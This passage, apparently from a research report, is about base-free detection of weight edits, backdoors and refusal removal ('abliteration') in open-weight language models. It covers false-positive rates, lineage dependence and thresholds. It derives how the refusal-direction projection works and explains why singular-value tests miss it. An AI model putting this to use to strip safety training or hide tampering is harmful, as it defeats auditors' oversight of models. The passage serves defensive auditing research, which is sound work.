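A version for knowledge edits would have to train on complete down-projection matrices, not on the updates alone. Edited examples are easy to produce, since Youssef and colleagues made thousands for their experiments. Clean examples are harder to get. A thousand edits of Llama-3-8B all start from one clean checkpoint, so they provide almost no information about how unedited matrices vary between models.

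The clean group would need down-projections from every layer of many independently trained models. It should also include ordinary fine-tunes and models with merged LoRA adapters, because a merged adapter can add outliers that resemble an edit. If the clean group contained only untouched base models, the classifier might learn to detect any modification.

The edited group should cover several editing methods, layers and edit strengths, with each edited matrix paired with its unedited version. Both versions should go through the same software and be stored at the same numerical precision. Otherwise the classifier could learn to recognize rounding patterns left by the editing code.

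The classifier should be tested on model families that are entirely absent from the training data, including their fine-tunes. A separate test should use an editing method absent from training, such as AlphaEdit. Randomly splitting edits of the same model between training and testing would repeat the problem with the adapter studies. For example, a classifier trained on GPT2-XL and GPT-J could do very well on those models using only the average similarity between rows, but miss edits in Llama 3, where ROME barely changes that statistic.

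## How often an unedited model would be flagged

A base-free test is useful only if it rarely flags unedited models. The tests on ROME edits don't include a false-positive rate. Youssef and colleagues took their unedited weights from only three models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. Even a test that flagged none of three independent unedited checkpoints could have a false-positive rate of 63%, because a test with that rate would still classify all three correctly 5% of the time.

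The closest thing to a measured rate comes from backdoor detection. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents a scanner that can run without a reference model and combines weight statistics with probes of the model's activations and outputs. The scanner labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Its false-positive rate was therefore 100% if "suspicious" counts as an alarm and zero if only "backdoored" does, though zero false alarms in 17 models is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The scanner might also do worse on new models, because these 22 were a development set.

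### Where the null distribution can come from

The simplest source of a null distribution is a random matrix, because theory gives the distribution almost exactly and the tester doesn't have to collect any clean models. But trained matrices have natural outliers, which make the nominal false-positive rate meaningless for them. Shuffling the suspect matrix's own entries gives a more realistic random matrix, but the unedited gpt-oss models still fail Prakash and Martin's shuffling test.

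A tester can also compare a layer with the others in the same checkpoint, for example by ranking 32 down-projections by their largest singular value. Some layer always comes first, so a rule that flags the top layer would flag every checkpoint, even though each layer would have only a 1 in 32 chance of coming first if the layers were interchangeable. The tester has to decide how big a lead is suspicious, and the other 31 layers provide little information about that.

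Layers also differ a lot without any editing. Xie and Alanwar computed the critical strength of every weight matrix in the transformer blocks of four language models. Within each model, the standard deviation of the critical strength was 44% to 91% of the mean, although this includes differences between types of matrix. In OLMoE, which has 64 small MLP blocks called experts in each layer, the critical strength varied 2.6-fold among the experts of a single layer.

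The same layer in sibling models (other models derived from the same base) is a much closer match. Full fine-tuning barely changes the leading singular values, so a strong edit in one sibling should stand out. The comparison fails if the edit was already in the base, because every sibling may then contain it. It also requires knowing which models are siblings, and a tester who knows that can often find the base and subtract its weights.

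The last option is a large collection of public models. The tester computes one score per checkpoint, such as its most extreme matrix statistic, and compares the suspect's score with those of N clean checkpoints:

p = (1 + number of clean checkpoints scoring at least as high) / (N + 1).

If an unedited suspect would be interchangeable with the clean checkpoints, flagging it when p is at most 1% gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%, whatever the distribution of scores. With N clean checkpoints, the smallest possible p is 1/(N + 1), so the tester needs at least 99 of them to use this threshold.

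A new model may not be interchangeable with older ones, because architectures and training methods change. Some models in the collection may also contain undisclosed edits. If 2% of the models have edits strong enough to put them at the top of the ranking, a threshold set at the top 1% falls among these edited models and misses about half of such edits.

### Models from one base are not independent samples

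Public collections contain many fine-tunes of a few popular models. If a base model has a natural outlier that triggers a false alarm, most of its fine-tunes will probably inherit it, so testing 100 of them would mostly repeat one observation.

Lineage tests show how much structure related models share. Zhu and colleagues' tests still recognized a common origin after one model had been fine-tuned on many tokens. *Witness Overlap* (2026) used a third related model to decide which of two related checkpoints was the parent. Two versions of the method were right in 93.5% and 95.3% of 1,542 cases. On GPT-2 and TinyLlama, adding random noise to the child's weights did not lower accuracy.

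A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If N checkpoints come in groups of k relatives whose results have correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent checkpoints. For example, 300 checkpoints made up of 30 descendants from each of 10 bases are worth about 19 if ρ is 0.5, and only 10 if relatives always give the same result.

If a test raises no false alarms on 300 independent clean checkpoints, its false-positive rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If those checkpoints provide only as much evidence as 10 independent ones, the same result puts the rate below 26%. The lineage database in *modelDNA* lists 37 bases. Even if they were all independent and a test flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could be nearly 8% at the same confidence level.

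### From matrices to checkpoints

A tester who checks many matrices needs a much stricter threshold for each one. Llama-3-8B has seven weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, or 224 in total. The table shows the effect of the number of matrices, calculated on the assumption that their false alarms are independent.

| Matrices tested | Clean checkpoints flagged at 1% per matrix | Rate per matrix needed for 1% per checkpoint |
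|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 32 (down-projections only) | 28% | 0.031% |
| 224 (all seven types) | 90% | 0.0045% |

If h matrices each have a false-positive rate of q and their false alarms are independent, the rate per checkpoint is 1 − (1 − q)^h. Matrices in the same model are unlikely to be independent. If their false alarms tend to occur together, fewer checkpoints are flagged, but each flagged checkpoint has more alarms on average. With 32 matrices at 1% each, the rate per checkpoint is between 1% and 32%, however the alarms are related. Dividing the desired checkpoint rate by the number of matrices therefore gives a per-matrix rate that always keeps the checkpoint rate at or below the target, and here it gives almost the same thresholds as the table.

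The power lost to this correction depends on the spectrum. For a Gaussian matrix of Llama-3-8B's shape, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.031% per matrix raises the threshold only from 1.536 to about 1.539, so the test loses almost no power. In the hypothetical heavy-tailed matrix with 410 tail values and α = 3, the same change raises the threshold from 14.5 to about 52. Real tails are bounded, so 52 is probably too high, but the correction could still hide most edits in a trained matrix.

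Such a low rate is also hard to verify directly. Showing that it is below 0.0045% per matrix requires about 67,000 independent clean matrices without a false alarm. Taking 224 matrices from each of 300 checkpoints gives enough matrices, but they are not all independent. It is simpler to reduce each checkpoint to one score and calibrate that score, because the calibration then accounts for any dependence between the checkpoint's matrices.

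### How many alarms would be correct

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if edited models are rare. Suppose one checkpoint in 10,000 is edited, and a test flags 95% of edited checkpoints and 1% of clean ones. Out of 10,000, it would flag about 100 clean checkpoints and at most one edited checkpoint, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of edited models. Nobody has measured the true share among public models, so these rows are also illustrations.

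| Share of checkpoints with an edit | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

The same test can therefore be nearly useless for scanning a model hub but quite informative about a checkpoint that someone already has good reason to suspect.

If one checkpoint in 10,000 has an edit, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would require testing it on over 30,000 independent clean checkpoints without a false alarm, far more separately trained language models than anyone could realistically collect.

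If a second test had the same accuracy as the first and its errors were unrelated, about 47% of the checkpoints flagged by both would contain an edit, up from 1%. But two statistics computed from the same singular values will often be wrong about the same checkpoints, so a test of the model's behavior might be a better second test.

### Merged adapters and corrected facts

Some ordinary changes to a model look like edits because they also have low rank. Merging a LoRA adapter is probably the most common. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, rank-256 adapters at the strength reached in training produced intruder dimensions in 0% of matrices in OLMo-2, 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral. Halving the learning rate for the Mistral adapter lowered its share to 27%.

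A base-free test can't identify intruders, so these figures are not its false-positive rates. But intruders are among a matrix's strongest singular vectors, which many base-free tests use. The figures suggest that the false-positive rate on merged adapters depends heavily on the base model and the training settings, so a test that rarely flags OLMo-2 adapters could flag most Mistral ones.

A merged adapter usually changes many matrices, while ROME changes one. A tester could therefore avoid some false alarms by flagging a checkpoint only if exactly one matrix looks unusual, but this rule would miss MEMIT edits and any ROME edit in a model that also has a merged adapter.

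Flagging a model that was edited to correct a fact is a true positive for a test of editing, but it doesn't show that anyone acted maliciously. Youssef and colleagues give the example of updating the German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. An editor could use ROME to make this correction or to insert a false name, and neither the spike's input direction nor its strength depends on whether the new answer is true.

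### Removing a refusal direction

Another common low-rank change removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. People often publish the resulting models openly, labeled "abliterated". *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) looked at the published descriptions of two such models. The description of one, based on Llama-3.1-8B, credits the original implementation of the technique, so the model's creator was not trying to hide the change.

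Suppose a unit vector r represents refusal in the model's token vectors. The standard change replaces each treated matrix W with

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. The difference is −r(rᵀW), a single spike of strength ‖rᵀW‖. Multiplying W′ by rᵀ from the left gives

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0,

because rᵀr = 1. The new matrix therefore can't write anything along r. In a matrix with at least as many columns as rows, this means that r is a left singular vector with a singular value of zero. Since the same r applies throughout the model, the same direction is missing from every treated matrix.

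For example, if the matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the new rows are (1.92, −0.96) and (−1.44, 0.72), and the singular values change from 3 and 2 to 2.68 and 0.

A test for unusually large singular values won't detect this change, because the projection can only shorten the matrix's outputs and so can't increase any singular value. In a Gaussian matrix of Llama-3-8B's shape, the spike would have a strength of about 1, above the critical strength of 0.73, but it would not produce an unusually large singular value because it exactly cancels part of W.

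The bottom of the spectrum is the place to look, because the bulk for a Gaussian down-projection of this shape starts at 0.47 and a value of zero would be obvious.

Saving the weights in low precision makes the smallest singular value only approximately zero. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding typically changes a weight by about 0.15% of the weights' standard deviation. If these errors behave like independent noise, they would raise the smallest singular value from 0 to about 0.0013, still far below 0.47. With an 8-bit format that keeps three binary digits after the leading 1, it would be around 0.02. These values are calculated for Gaussian weights, not measured on a treated checkpoint.

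Square matrices are much harder to test because, as Staats and colleagues point out, their singular values are typically concentrated near zero even before any edit. The attention output matrices of Llama-3-8B are 4,096 by 4,096. In an unedited Gaussian matrix of that size, the smallest singular value is typically about 0.00013. After refusal removal and rounding to bfloat16, it would be around 0.00002, but nearly one unedited matrix in ten would have a value at least that small.

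An uncalibrated check of the smallest singular value seems unreliable on real models. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that it gave false alarms on 17 of 21 ordinary public checkpoints. Square matrices may be part of the reason. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the attention matrices of a 12-layer transformer over 30,000 training steps, and the smallest singular value did not collapse to zero in any of them. This result slightly favors the check, but it covers only one model, and a value can be very small without collapsing to zero.

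Testing all the matrices together should work better, because the edited ones all lack the same direction. A tester can place the 32 attention output matrices side by side to form one 4,096 by 131,072 matrix. If the 32 are independent Gaussian matrices and the tester rescales the rows of the combined matrix to length 1, its singular values lie between 0.82 and 1.18. Refusal removal would leave one singular value at about 0.0015 after rounding. Unedited square matrices also have near-zero directions, but these differ from one matrix to the next, so they mostly disappear in this test.

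But a direction can be missing for innocent reasons. GPT2-XL and GPT-J use layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a token vector's coordinates before each block processes it. Anyone can therefore remove the direction whose coordinates are all equal from every output matrix without changing what the model computes. Weight decay may also shrink the matrices' component along it during training, since that component has no effect on the output. A tester can recognize this case from the equal coordinates, but other cases may be less obvious.

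### An audit that uses the base model

For comparison, *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested a detector of refusal removal that uses a trusted reference model. The paper's registry contains 273 checkpoints from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, but limited computing power restricted the evaluation to 94, of which 57 had refusal removed and 37 had benign changes.

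The detector adds two standardized scores. One measures how much the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, relative to the reference. The other is the share of the weight difference's squared norm that lies in its strongest singular component, averaged over the attention output and down-projection matrices in the middle layers. A separate model judged the checkpoints' responses to decide which checkpoints had lost their refusals.

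| Detector | AUC | Detection rate on a held-out family | False-positive rate on a held-out family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight score | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

Hurtado set the threshold for the held-out figures using the other families. With only 37 negatives, the 95% interval for the combined false-positive rate is 3% to 22%.

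When Hurtado set the threshold on the full set, the detector flagged 3 of 26 benign fine-tunes and 2 of 9 model merges, which combine the weights of several models. These samples are too small to show that merges are flagged more often, but the overall false-positive rate could depend on the mix of benign models. The weight score also doesn't distinguish between removing refusals and adding them. A model modified to refuse more often received the maximum score of 1.0.

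These results are good enough to help choose models for manual review, which is the use Hurtado suggests. Large-scale screening is demanding, even with a reference model. With 90% detection and an 11% false-positive rate, only about 8% of alarms would be correct if 1% of checkpoints had lost their refusals. In Hurtado's evaluation set, the share was 61%.

A base-free test with a high AUC could still miss almost every edit at a false-positive rate low enough for a large model hub. If the scores of edited and clean models follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to 50% power at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 8% at 0.01%.

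### An evaluation that would give a usable rate

A useful evaluation of a base-free test would use the lineage (a separately trained base and all its descendants) as its basic unit. As with a trained classifier, no relative of a test model should influence the threshold. Researchers should report the number of lineages and calculate uncertainty by resampling lineages, not checkpoints. Training small models from scratch could add lineages with little compute, but a rate measured on them may not hold for larger models.

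The negatives should cover the same range of clean models that a trained classifier would need, from untouched bases to merged LoRA adapters, plus model merges and adapters as strong as the Mistral one. Each group should have its own false-positive rate, because a single average would depend on how many models of each kind the researchers included. Models with refusals removed or strengthened need a separate category because they count as positives in a test for any low-rank change but as negatives in a test for changed facts. Models with legitimate fact corrections belong with the edited models, since the test is meant to detect edits regardless of intent.

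The researchers should choose the statistic, the matrices to examine and the threshold before scoring the test lineages. In their prediction study, Xie and Alanwar similarly wrote the pass marks into the analysis code before running any scans. The researchers should set the threshold to target a stated false-positive rate per checkpoint and publish the actual rate on the test lineages, even if it misses the target.

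They would then edit the clean test models with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit and report the test's power at the same threshold. They should group the results by θ divided by the critical strength of the original matrix, for example below 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 5, and above 5. The researchers have the clean weights, so they can calculate both θ and the critical strength exactly for a chosen edge, although the test itself doesn't use those weights. Ordinary fact edits should make up a large part of the sample, because a test that detects only artificially strong spikes would have little practical use.
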